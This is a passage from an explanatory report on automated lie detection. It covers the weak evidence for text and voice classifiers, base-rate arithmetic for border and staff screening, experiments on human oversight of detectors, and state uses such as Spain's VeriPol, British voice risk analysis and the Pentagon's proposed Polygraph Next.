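This is strong evidence against a verbal sign of lying that appears in every kind of text. It is weaker evidence about police statements, because the volunteers were writing persuasive essays with little at stake. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that the techniques of arguing may hide traces that other lies would leave. The volunteers could also write both essays from general knowledge, whereas a truthful witness can draw on a memory of the event and a liar has to invent one.

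### When a high score means little

Errors in the labels a model learns from limit how well it can detect lies. In the 2026 review, only 12.46% of reports had fully verifiable labels. In the largest group, 38%, the labels came from telling people to lie or be honest, with little control over what they then wrote. In another 26%, researchers inferred who had lied, for example from court decisions or human readers' impressions.

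The worst of these labels are based on readers' impressions of whether a statement is true. If readers judge 54% of statements correctly, a model that copied their judgments perfectly would score 100% when tested against those labels, but it would also judge only 54% of statements correctly.

A court verdict doesn't show which statements were lies, because it concerns a charge, and a guilty defendant may say many true things in the witness box. Fact-checking doesn't show whether a speaker lied either. *A Personal Model of Trumpery* compared Donald Trump's factually correct tweets with his incorrect ones and found that the incorrect ones were longer and in some ways more complex, although theory predicts that lies are shorter and simpler. The theory may be wrong, or Trump may have believed some of the incorrect tweets.

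*Semantics of Subterfuge* (Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb, 2026) tested 13 language models on seven datasets, two of them from courts. Its measure was F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On statements from Italian criminal hearings, the best model scored 72. On the 121 American trial statements that video researchers also use, scores ranged from 14 to 85, largely because each model's test contained only about a dozen statements. Repeating the test on ten different divisions of the data lowered one model's score from 78 to 61 and raised another's from 48 to 63.

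GPT-4o, given four labelled examples with each statement, performed best, averaging 78. That is promising for a model with no special training. But the labels come from the outcomes of public trials, and GPT-4o's training data may have included reports of them. A fair test would use cases that could not have been in that data.

In the same researchers' tests, several models also scored a perfect 100 on a set of genuine and fake book reviews. The researchers found the explanation in earlier work on the same reviews. The word "thriller" appeared only in the fake reviews and "Stephen" only in the genuine ones. This was because the two groups covered different books, so the models could get every answer right by recognising the book.

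Hotel reviews, the most reused data in the field, carry a similar risk. About a quarter of the reports in the 2026 review used them. The genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid workers on another website wrote the fakes. A model can therefore score well by distinguishing guests from paid writers. Testing on held-back reviews from the same collection does not expose this shortcut, because those reviews contain the same differences between the two groups.

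### Lies made mostly of truth

In most research, participants invent a whole story, but most liars add false details to a true one, according to *Cues to deception*, a study of Italian speakers. It mentions a convicted murderer who told the truth about one part of the day and lied about another. Only five of the 289 reports in the 2026 review dealt specifically with such embedded lies.

In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had about a thousand people describe a real event, such as a job interview or a speeding fine. Each person also wrote a version with lies that would benefit them, such as claiming that someone else was driving, and then marked which parts were false. A typical deceptive account was about two-thirds true, and many of the lies drew on the writer's own past. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B told the truthful and deceptive accounts apart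 with 64% accuracy.

That is ten points below the average in the 2026 review, and the lower figure is probably a better guide to accuracy with real suspects. Liars who draw on their own experience supply the names, places and sensory detail that many classifiers treat as signs of truth. The woman with the Leeds alibi would benefit in this way.

### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that accuracy has reached a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Their main reason is that methods with little in common have similar accuracy. Trained readers who score statements against a checklist of features, such as sensory detail, reach about 70%. Interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach about 71%, and software reaches 74.4%.

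"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for the 75% figure, which is an average. Plenty of individual models score higher, including FLAN-T5, which reached 83% on opinions. The evidence shows only that typical performance has stopped improving. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers often tested the checklists on the same small samples they had used to develop them, which inflates accuracy, and much of the research on people and software uses similar staged lies. If all the methods rely on the same kind of data, they may share a limit that comes from the data rather than from language itself. The review is consistent with this, since it concludes only that current research practices are unlikely to lift the ceiling.

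They still consider software the best method available for judging statements, because it beats unaided people, matches the checklists and can process far more text. They propose a large shared collection of lies in many languages that researchers could use to train a general model and compare results fairly.

Better interviews could also help by giving the software more to analyse. Lie detection was 71% accurate with interviews that make lying harder, compared with 56% with standard ones. However, techniques such as unexpected questions have worked less consistently in collectivistic cultures.

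Interviewers can also draw out details that someone could check, such as receipts, phone calls and named witnesses. Counting these details distinguishes lies from truth with about 60% accuracy, but checking them is far more effective. Software could list the checkable claims in a long statement for the police to follow up. The date on the woman's train ticket could show that her alibi is false, which no analysis of her sentence could do. Used this way, the software would help the police find evidence, and nobody would need to rely on it to assess her honesty.

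To show that software can exceed the ceiling using words alone, researchers would have to publish a finished model and leave it unchanged. Another team would then test it on new statements from face-to-face interviews, with independent proof of who lied and with many of the lies embedded in true accounts. The model would need to stay clearly above 75% accuracy on equal numbers of liars and truthful people, and do so again in another language and on another kind of lie. The test would also have to be large, because a score of 80% on 100 people is compatible with a true accuracy of about 72% to 88%, while the same score on 1,000 people narrows the range to about 77% to 83%.

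## What happens when a lie detector screens thousands of people?

If a border agency tested every traveller with a detector that correctly classified 75% of liars and 75% of truthful people, nearly everyone it flagged would be telling the truth, unless a large share of travellers were lying. Asking more questions adds more false alarms, and a stricter threshold for flagging people lets more liars through. Officers can check the people it flags, but this takes time and misses every liar the detector clears. In experiments, people who could overrule a detector accused fewer people than the detector flagged, but were less accurate.

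### Why most flags are wrong

The chance that a flagged person is lying is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the detector's sensitivity (*s*), its specificity (*c*) and the base rate of liars (*p*):

PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1−c)(1−p))

The top of the fraction is the number of liars the detector flags, as a share of all travellers. The bottom adds the truthful travellers it flags by mistake, also as a share of all travellers.

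Suppose 100 of 100,000 travellers lie, and a lie detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 75%. It flags 75 of the liars. It also flags a quarter of the 99,900 truthful travellers, which is 24,975 people. Only 75 of the 25,050 people flagged are lying, about 0.3%.

The detector flags 75% of liars and 25% of truthful people, so a flag always triples the odds that someone is lying. If a detective already thinks a suspect has an even chance of being guilty, a flag raises the odds to three to one, which is useful. For a traveller, it raises the chance of lying only from one in 1,000 to about three in 1,000.

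| Share of travellers who lie | Liars flagged, per 100,000 travellers | Truthful people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 750 | 24,750 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 3,750 | 23,750 | 13.6% |
| 25% | 18,750 | 18,750 | 50% |
| 50% | 37,500 | 12,500 | 75% |

A quarter of all travellers would have to lie for half the flags to be right. The last row shows the usual laboratory set-up, which is one reason laboratory results look so much better. When one traveller in 1,000 lies, a detector that catches 75 of the 100 liars can wrongly flag no more than 75 of the 99,900 truthful people if half its flags are to be right. That requires a specificity of 99.92%, far higher than any in the research on faces, voices or words.

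Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik did this calculation with iBorderCtrl's own accuracy figures and got almost the same results. They also found that the project's public documents did not make clear what share of travellers its developers expected to lie at the border. Without an estimate of that share, a border guard cannot work out how likely it is that a flagged traveller is lying.

The base rate also depends on which lies count. The National Research Council thought that US security staff who had let secrets slip, for instance in "pillow talk", were probably far more common than spies. A border agency could raise its base rate by counting every traveller who lies about having food in their bag. More of its flags would then be correct, but most would be for minor lies like that.

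An officer also learns very little when someone passes. In the example, 99.97% of the people who pass are truthful, but so are 99.9% of all travellers. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among US polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing the test "cleared" a person of suspicion.

### One traveller, many questions

So far the detector has given one verdict per person, but some systems score every answer in a border interview. If each truthful answer has a 25% chance of being flagged, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions should expect four flags. The traveller's chance of finishing with no flags is 0.75^16, or about 1%. For 90% of honest travellers to finish without a flag, the detector would have to correctly judge about 99.3% of truthful answers.

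An agency could instead act only on people with several flags. But a smuggler may lie only about what is in his suitcase. He would get 4.5 flags on average, just half a flag more than an honest traveller. If the agency stopped everyone with eight or more flags, it would stop about 3% of honest travellers and 5% of smugglers like him.

These figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one answer doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. This is probably untrue. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reproduce iBorderCtrl's results for nine truthful participants whose faces the software had not seen in training. The software was 100% accurate for three of them but only 38% accurate for another. Errors seem to cluster in particular people, perhaps because of how their faces move or how they react to being questioned.

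In the extreme case, the detector would flag every answer from a quarter of honest travellers and none from the rest. An honest traveller's chance of at least one flag would then be 25% instead of 99%. This is better for most people but much worse for the flagged quarter, since the machine would probably flag them again on every trip. At 38% accuracy, an honest person would average about ten flags in 16 answers, which a guard would reasonably find more suspicious than four.

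### Choosing a threshold

An agency that flags too many innocent people can raise the threshold for flagging someone, but it will then miss more liars. The National Research Council illustrated this with 10,000 hypothetical government employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered higher than polygraph screening could achieve.

| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that spares most loyal staff |
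|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold, the test is right about more than 99.5% of employees, but simply passing everyone would be right about 99.9%.

The National Research Council also calculated how the same test would perform on 10,000 criminal suspects if half of them were guilty. Between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. It therefore warned people satisfied with the polygraph in criminal investigations not to assume it is fit for screening.

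The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist does more harm to both sides than wrongly rejecting an airport baggage screener, because the physicist and the employer would find each other harder to replace. A missed spy does more damage the more secrets he can reach. At a nuclear weapons laboratory both mistakes do serious harm, so neither column of the table gives a good result. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. The US Energy Department ended its blanket polygraph screening of staff and job applicants on 30 October 2006, according to Cumming's 2007 report to Congress, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

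Agencies that keep screening seem to prefer a threshold at which few people fail. In one set of 8,784 US Defense Department tests, only 290 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or gave the examiner substantive information. The National Research Council inferred from such low figures that most people who posed a serious security threat would pass these tests. It thought even three tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI.

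A test that catches few spies may still frighten some away or prompt others to confess. The National Research Council thought this likely, but found little scientific evidence about deterrence. The effect would weaken if people learned that nobody failed.

### The cost of further checks

Supporters of screening can reply that the machine only selects people for closer examination. In iBorderCtrl's design, a border guard would interview the travellers the system flagged. The National Research Council similarly recommended that, if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead to an investigation and never directly to a sanction.

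This reply is sound but limited. Suppose officers at the imaginary border have time to search 1,000 people. They should find one liar if they choose at random from all travellers, and three if they choose at random from those the detector flagged. They might find more by starting with the highest scores.

But checking everyone the detector flags would require 25,050 extra interviews. At ten minutes each, they would take 4,175 hours, or about 56 hours for every liar among those flagged, even if the interviewers never made a mistake. The EU already screens air passengers' booking records by computer, and staff check the resulting matches by hand. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) casts doubt on whether that system could cope if it wrongly flagged more than 10% of passengers, whereas the detector in the example wrongly flags 25%.

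The follow-up also has to use better evidence than the first test. Suppose the agency sent everyone flagged to a second detector of the same quality. Even if the two detectors' errors were independent, fewer than 1% of those who failed both would be liars. A traveller would have to fail seven such tests in a row before she was more likely than not to be lying, and only 13 of the 100 liars would fail all seven. In practice the errors would not be independent, because nerves that set off the first machine will probably set off the second.

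If no better evidence exists, the suspicion may never go away. The National Research Council discusses a report by a commission on FBI security, which found that several hundred polygraph cases at the CIA had remained unresolved. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". The prospect of a false result may also discourage good candidates from applying. The National Research Council advised against combining such harms and benefits into a single total, because science cannot determine how to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy.

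Further checks on flagged travellers won't catch the 25 liars whom the detector clears. Suppose officers who used to question everyone caught 40 of the 100 liars. If they now question only flagged travellers and are no better at it, they will catch 30. They would have about four times as long for each person, so they might improve, but they would have to catch liars a third more often to match their old total. An agency that wants to save staff time therefore has to show that its officers use the extra time with each traveller well, because otherwise the machine could shorten queues but let more smugglers through.

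### Does a human in charge correct the errors?

The last safeguard is an officer who can reject the machine's verdict. Researchers have tested this with written statements and members of the public.

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week. The liars had to present someone else's plan as their own. Software trained on most of the statements judged the rest, and so did 586 people. Some of these people judged without help, while the others saw a slider set to the software's estimate, which they could move either freely or by no more than ten points.

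*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,040 people each judged whether one statement about someone's weekend plans was true. They knew that half the statements were lies, and they earned 50 pence for a correct answer. An accusation could cost the statement's writer a bonus. One group had no detector, another always saw its verdict, and a third could buy the verdict for five pence. A fourth could ask to buy it but never received it.

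| Experiment | People alone | Software alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, free to overrule | 50% | 69% | 51% |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, ten-point limit | 50% | 69% | 67% |
| von Schenk and colleagues, verdict always shown | 46% | 67% | 56% |
| von Schenk and colleagues, verdict for sale | 46% | 67% | 51% |

In every case, people with the software were less accurate than the software alone. Kleinberg and Verschuere found that people who could freely overrule the software caught only 25% of the liars, while the software alone caught 76%. They cleared more of the truthful writers, 76% against the software's 60%. But seeing the software's estimate made almost no difference, since people who never saw it caught 24% of liars and cleared 78% of truthful writers.

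The group with the ten-point limit cleared 74% of truthful writers and still caught 60% of the liars. They were no better than the software at telling liars from truthful people, with an accuracy index of 0.74 against its 0.75. They mostly moved its estimates towards "truthful", much as a stricter threshold for flagging liars would have done, rather than correcting its mistakes.

Von Schenk and colleagues mainly studied how often people accuse others of lying. Without a detector, 19% of judges called the statement a lie. This rose to 30% when every judge saw the detector's verdict, and to 32% when judges could buy it, which about a third did. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of buyers made the accusation, compared with 40% of judges who were shown the verdict without asking. In a fourth group, judges who asked for a verdict but did not get one accused only slightly more often than others in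 that group, and the difference could be chance. So the buyers probably accused so often because of the verdict, not because they were more suspicious by nature.

The published percentages also show whether the extra accusations were right. Each group had 510 judges. Those without a detector made 40 correct accusations and 58 false ones. When everyone saw the verdict, they made 94 correct accusations and 61 false ones, so nearly all the extra accusations were right. When judges could buy the verdict, they made 83 correct accusations but 79 false ones.

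People might trust a detector more if they knew how accurate it was. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this with 373 people and an invented AI. Each participant judged ten statements about events such as operations and car accidents. The researchers told half of them that the AI was 89% accurate and the other half that it was 54% accurate. Each of the AI's verdicts came with a confidence level.

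People relied more on the better AI, but not enough to preserve its accuracy. Its accuracy index was 0.90 alone and 0.76 when people made the final judgment. The weak AI's index was 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected people to follow the good AI more closely when it was confident, but the more confident either AI was that someone had lied, the further people moved from its verdict. The scale may explain part of this, since people who prefer answers near the middle will end up furthest from an extreme verdict. But that would apply equally to verdicts of "truthful", and people departed from those much less. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and are reluctant to call someone a liar. Their participants had no money at stake and did not know what would happen to the person they accused.

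These experiments seem to disagree about whether putting a human in charge leads to more accusations or fewer, largely because they make different comparisons. In the von Schenk experiment, the detector alone would have called 64% of the statements lies. People who saw its verdicts made accusations less than half as often, but still more often than people without a detector.

The results still conflict on whether merely seeing a verdict makes people accuse more. It did in the von Schenk experiment, but it made almost no difference in Kleinberg and Verschuere's when participants could overrule the verdict freely. Von Schenk and colleagues showed a plain "true" or "false", which may be harder to ignore than the position of a slider. They also told people that half the statements were lies, which may have made an accusation feel safer. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

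People can also trust a detector too much. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave participants transcripts of old episodes of *To Tell the Truth* and asked which of the three contestants was genuine. After guessing, participants saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. One AI was right 20% of the time, worse than picking at random. People who did not know this followed it often enough to do worse than they had on their own. Those who knew its accuracy did no worse than on their own. An AI that was 60% accurate helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy.

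People relied too heavily on inaccurate advice in this study and too little on accurate advice in the experiment with the invented AI. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since telling someone that she lied about her operation is more unpleasant than calling a game show contestant an impostor. Knowing how accurate the advice was protected people from the inaccurate advice but did not make them use the accurate advice fully. An agency should therefore tell its officers how often the detector is wrong, but cannot expect this alone to produce good decisions.

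Border officers may not behave like any of these volunteers. An officer who believes in the machine, or whose supervisor will ask why she ignored a flag, might follow it as readily as the people who paid for a verdict. If officers behaved like the von Schenk judges who always saw the verdict, they would accuse about 37 liars and 23,900 truthful people among 100,000 travellers with 100 liars. The detector alone would accuse about 47,000 truthful people, roughly twice as many, but the officers would still make about 650 false accusations for every liar they caught. Officers who knew how rare liars were might accuse far fewer people, both liars and truthful travellers.

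How well human reviewers catch errors can also depend on the algorithm they are checking. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested four commercial algorithms for face recognition, where reviewers can at least compare two photographs. Reviewers accepted false matches more or less often depending on which algorithm had proposed them and how strictly it was set.

Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice things the software could not, such as a visitor planning to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the Underground does not reach. Their participants rarely knew enough about a stranger's plans to do this. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people improve on an AI's results at tasks where they were already better than the AI, and worsen them where the AI was better. An officer who sees only the interview that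 the software analyses is probably less accurate than the software. She is more accurate if she can also open the suitcase or ring the hotel. The human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems is therefore likely to help a wrongly flagged traveller only if the officer has the time and means to find new information.

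## How have police and other state agencies used lie detectors?

Spain's National Police and Britain's benefits offices adopted lie detection software after early trials that counted the people it caught but could not show how often it was wrong. Both later dropped it. American police have used voice stress analysis in interrogations, where a suspect who believes the machine works may confess even if it doesn't. The Pentagon now wants $30.3 million to develop a new kind of polygraph.

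### VeriPol in Spain

Reporting a robbery that never happened is a crime in Spain, and the National Police suspected that many people did it to claim insurance. Police representatives asked a group of researchers, including a police officer working at the Interior Ministry, whether software could identify false reports from their wording alone. *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting software, VeriPol.

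VeriPol converted the words in a report to their dictionary forms, then counted them, along with parts of speech and sentences. A statistical procedure discarded the features that did little to separate true reports from false ones and weighted the rest. Other things being equal, mentioning a lawyer raised the estimated odds that a report was false by about half, while mentioning a bus cut them by about 40%. The officer saw the result as a percentage.

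VeriPol's developers found that false reports tended to be short, to focus on the stolen goods and to contain phrases such as "could not see". They often described an attack from behind, an attacker in a motorcycle helmet or an expensive phone. True reports more often described the attacker's beard or height, or mentioned a neighbour or a doctor. These patterns are plausible, but an honest report can also contain several of the features that VeriPol treated as signs of a false one. For example, if a motorcyclist in a helmet grabs a woman's iPhone from behind, she would truthfully report those details and say that she could not see his face.

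The developers trained VeriPol on 1,122 reports from 2015, 588 false and 534 true. An experienced officer spent two years classifying them and set aside many he was unsure about. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia assessment coordinated by Martínez Garay (2025), explains that the police had proof for the reports labelled false, typically a confession. VeriPol therefore learned from lies the police had already caught, and might not recognise the kind that fools experienced officers.

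To test the model, the developers trained it on all the reports except one, had it judge that one, and repeated this for every report. It was right 91.5% of the time, compared with an average of 74% for text software. The developers also gave 659 of the reports to two police officers who did not know the labels.

| | Accuracy | False reports caught | True reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 76% | 86% | 63% |
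| Second officer | 73% | 97% | 39% |
| VeriPol, same reports | 93% | 96% | 89% |

Ordinary people tend to believe what they hear, but these officers disbelieved many genuine victims, and the second rejected 61% of them. Such suspicion could also have affected VeriPol, because officers wrote the text it analysed. *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, quotes one officer as saying, "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says." An officer who doubts a complainant may write a shorter and vaguer report, and the percentage the software produces would then reflect his own doubt. The police told the Valencia team that they knew of this problem and that it was one reason an officer always made the final decision. That safeguard is weak if the officer treats the percentage as independent confirmation of what he already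 thought.

The accuracy figures also come from a sample in which about half the reports were false. The police proved only 4% of Spanish robbery reports false in 2015. If that were the true share, only about 28% of the reports VeriPol flagged would be false, given the error rates from the developers' main test. The developers thought the true share could be around 57%, in which case about 93% of its flags would be right. They took the 57% from the police department that was most successful at exposing false reports and assumed that the rest of the country was similar. They also pointed out that more than 80% of robbery cases remained unsolved. Martínez Garay replies that this may only mean that street robberies are hard to solve.

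### Why the pilot could not show who had lied

In June 2017 the developers tried VeriPol for a week in Murcia and another in Málaga. They ran it on every new robbery report and on all robbery cases still open from that year. Officers then questioned people whose reports it had rated as probably false. The paper's table of results lists 31 cases closed as false in Murcia and 49 in Málaga, although its text gives 25 and 39. In an average June the two cities had closed about 3 and 12 such cases. About 83% of the people questioned confessed.

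Officers closed a case as false only when the complainant confessed to lying. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues argue that at least 83% of VeriPol's flags must therefore have been right, because some liars probably did not confess. This follows only if nobody confessed falsely and if officers questioned everyone the software flagged, or a fair sample of them. If they picked the most suspicious complainants from a longer list, the 83% partly measures the officers' judgment. Martínez Garay notes that the developers did not publish how many reports VeriPol analysed or flagged. They also gave no figure for false reports among those it cleared.

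The jump in closed cases is hard to interpret too. The officers worked through five months of open cases in a week, while two visiting specialists in false reports supervised them. They might have obtained as many confessions by questioning the same number of people without the software. To find out, the developers would have needed a comparison group of complainants whom officers chose in the usual way.

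*Applications of Data Science in Policing* reports that all 21 officers who answered a survey thought VeriPol could be useful for investigating robberies, although only 18 said they had used it.

### How VeriPol fell out of use

The police introduced VeriPol nationally in October 2018 and ran it on about 84,000 complaints over the next two years. In 2019, the busiest year on record, they analysed 49,702 complaints and opened cases for faking a crime in 2,338 of them, or 4.7%. That share is barely higher than the share of complaints the police had proved false before they had the software. Martínez Garay concludes that either false reports are much rarer than the developers supposed, or VeriPol was missing most of them.

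The police did not keep track of what VeriPol contributed. They told the Valencia team that they had identified 511 false robbery reports in 2022, but not whether anyone had used the software in those cases. Investigators had no rules on when to use it or what to do with a high score. If they ran it and got a high score, they could call the complainant back for questioning.

Many officers stopped using VeriPol, and in 2022 they ran it only 3,762 times up to October. Several told AlgorithmWatch that they had received no proper training or did not find the tool accurate, and one said that the word "pocketknife" could be enough for it to classify a report as true. Trainers had visited 21 police headquarters and taught 670 officers, but the training was mainly about how to question suspected liars politely. Two years after the launch, the station in Vigo still had not installed the program.

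Money also played a part. The creators had given VeriPol to the police for free but wanted payment for supervising and updating it, and the two sides had still not signed an agreement in late 2022. After the first year, nobody retrained it on new reports. The police said they did not want to encourage its use in the meantime, because the goods that thieves steal change over the years and they could no longer vouch for its reliability. Their concern was reasonable, since the software gave weight to a particular model of Samsung phone.

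The National Police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). The Interior Ministry said the reason was that the tool's results were not valid in judicial proceedings. This is an odd reason, because the police had always described VeriPol as an aid to investigators, and it does not explain why they adopted it in 2018. The EU had published the AI Act three months earlier, and the Valencia report had appeared weeks before. Either may have hastened the decision, but officers had largely abandoned VeriPol two years earlier.

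Outsiders had little chance to check any of this at the time. Civio, a Spanish investigative newsroom, asked the ministry for VeriPol's technical specifications in February 2023. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to provide the information, but the ministry sent only links to press releases.

### Voice analysis for benefit claimants

The British government tested its lie detector at more sites and published its conclusions sooner. ITPro's *Voice analysis 'lie detector' to fight benefit fraud* reported that John Hutton, the minister for work and pensions, had announced a trial of "voice risk analysis" to catch people cheating the benefits system. The outsourcing company Capita supplied the software, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), the same Nemesysco product that missed about four in five lies in the Oklahoma jail. Staff telephoned people who claimed help with rent and local taxes,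 while the software looked for changes in their voices. The staff were also trained to question claimants and read their behaviour. Claimants they judged high-risk faced further checks.

The London borough of Harrow began the first pilot in May 2007. It flagged 119 people, about 12% of those assessed, and investigators found that 43 of them were receiving the wrong amount of benefit, according to TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers*. The council put its savings at £336,711. ITPro's *Is voice risk analysis a sound investment?* quotes a Harrow councillor calling the technology "highly effective". The Department for Work and Pensions thought the first results from 14 local authorities were positive enough to offer £1.5 million for further pilots, according to ITPro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud*.

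By Harrow's figures, 36% of its flags uncovered a wrong payment. Judging that rate requires knowing how many wrong payments the council would have found among the roughly 870 people it did not flag. If it had investigated 119 of them chosen at random and found only five wrong payments, the software or the staff using it would have deserved credit, but if it had found 40, the voice analysis would have added almost nothing. A wrong payment also does not prove a lie, because claimants misunderstand forms and councils make mistakes.

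A job centre pilot in Nottingham had almost the same success rate, but officials drew the opposite conclusion. *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants* (Golding, 2009) reported that only 37% of the people the system first identified as lying turned out to be lying, and that the department decided not to use the technology in job centres.

The council pilots continued until the end of 2009. They cost £2.16 million, and 23 of the 24 authorities in the last round reported results, according to a news story from The Register reposted as *Lie detectors abandoned*. *DWP ditches lie detector plans*, an article on the claimants' website Benefits and Work, reports that only five pilots showed any success. In its answer to *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), the department said it could not conclude that the software worked "effectively and consistently" with benefit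 claims, so it had decided not to use it.

Trying the software in many places exposed the problem. A few councils could get good results by luck or because they had skilful interviewers, and a government that had looked only at Harrow would have seen a success. The national decision did not bind councils, however. Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, a critic's blog post, reports that at least one council was still using the software about two years later and defended it by citing the size of central government's cuts to its budget.

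### Voice stress analysis in interrogations

American police have used voice stress analysis mainly on suspects. By 2008, US law enforcement agencies had spent millions of dollars on it, according to the National Institute of Justice, the government body that published the jail study. Each local department decides whether to buy the software, so no single evaluation can end its use as the British one did. Detectives can also value it whether or not it is accurate, because a suspect may stop denying a crime when they tell him he has failed the test.

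Innocent people may confess too. In January 1998, someone stabbed 12-year-old Stephanie Crowe to death in her bedroom in Escondido, California. Detectives questioned her 14-year-old brother Michael over several sessions and tested him with the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer. They told him the test showed deception, although his sister's murder could explain any stress in his voice. He eventually said that he must have killed her but could not remember doing it. Prosecutors dropped the case after a laboratory found Stephanie's blood on another man's shirt. In *Crowe v. County of San Diego* (2010), a federal appeals court concluded that the interrogation violated Michael's constitutional rights, and in 2012 a judge declared him factually innocent.

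The detectives also lied to him about other evidence, so the machine was not the only pressure on him. A suspect who knows he was never at the scene can dismiss an invented fingerprint as a trick or a mistake. But if he believes that a scientific instrument can see into his mind, a failed test may make him doubt his own memory.

### Does a lie detector work as a prop?

Some defenders of lie detectors argue that a machine is useful as long as people believe it works. The best evidence for this is that arrestees in the Oklahoma jail seemed to lie less about drugs when voice analysis software was running. The effect may well be real, but it does not easily carry over to interrogations. In the jail, urine samples showed who had told the truth. A detective who obtains a murder confession has no such test, so he may not notice that he has frightened an innocent suspect into confessing.

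Confessions can also mislead detectives about how well the machine works, much as they distort studies of the polygraph. Even a false confession seems to confirm the machine's result until other evidence contradicts it. If a suspect keeps denying the crime, the detective may see that as stubbornness rather than a sign that the machine was wrong.

Deterrence was part of the plan in Spain from the start. The police told VeriPol's developers that people would make fewer false reports if they knew the tool existed, and Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* quotes one developer expressing the same hope. Martínez Garay suspects this is why the ministry publicised the tool so heavily in 2018 and 2019. The ministry later told AlgorithmWatch that reports of robbery and some kinds of theft had fallen since the launch.

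That fall could mean that fewer people were lying, or that some real victims stayed away because they feared a computer would wrongly flag them as lying. *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) reports on interviews and focus groups that the British department commissioned to find out whether voice analysis might put people off making valid claims. An agency that counts only the drop in reports or claims would record both effects as savings.

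A lie detector used as a prop also depends on its reputation. A suspect who has read that voice stress analysis does about as well as guessing should worry less about failing a test. Professional criminals and spies are among the people most likely to have read this, and a frightened teenager probably has not. If the test works only because suspects believe in it, a department gains nothing by paying for real software instead of using an inert box.

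### EyeDetect

Police have also bought eye-tracking tests. *The race to create a perfect lie detector*, a 2019 Guardian article by Amit Katwala, reported that customers of Converus, which makes EyeDetect, included dozens of local US police departments and the government of Afghanistan. British police were piloting the test to measure the rehabilitation of sex offenders.

It is hard to check an offender's rehabilitation with any lie detector. The police are not asking about a known incident, so they often cannot find out afterwards whether a failed test was right. They may still value the test as a prop that prompts admissions. But an offender who passes may also receive less supervision, and the admissions do not make up for wrongly clearing someone who is still dangerous.

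### The Pentagon's Polygraph Next

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out background checks for the US government, wants to replace or improve the polygraph. Its budget request for 2027 includes a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, which would cost $30.3 million over five years. The agency asked for $6.42 million in the first year and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million in each of the following four, according to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 25 September 2026, Congress had not approved the money.

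The agency wants machine-learning software that scores tests automatically, and sensors that take bodily readings without touching the person. It would use them to vet staff and to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might leak secrets or do other damage. In 2023 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose two companies to build prototypes. One of them, Presage Technologies, says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras. The other, Altec Research, built a device that tracks head movements, facial skin temperature and pore activity.

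Contactless sensors would make a test more comfortable and perhaps quicker, but they would not make it easier to tell fear from lying. A camera can also take readings from people who do not know they are being tested, which is hardly possible with a blood-pressure cuff.

It is unclear how much further the agency wants to go. Sternstein obtained declassified slides showing that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When she asked the agency about criticism of these plans, it said its current polygraph research does not involve voice or facial analysis, generative AI or large language models.

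The slides and the statement could both be accurate. The agency may have dropped some of the work after July or kept it separate from the polygraph programme. Its reply did not mention the other kinds of AI model that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language. VeriPol was a model of that general kind, but not a large language model. The agency ruled out facial coding, but that does not exclude cameras, since both prototypes from 2023 can take readings from a face without classifying its expressions.

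The request comes while the Pentagon is hunting for leakers. It has given polygraph tests to about 50 officers on the Joint Staff after news stories about shrinking US weapons stockpiles, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In that article, the law professor Marion Oswald says she fears new lie detectors will serve more as a psychological prop than a scientific tool.

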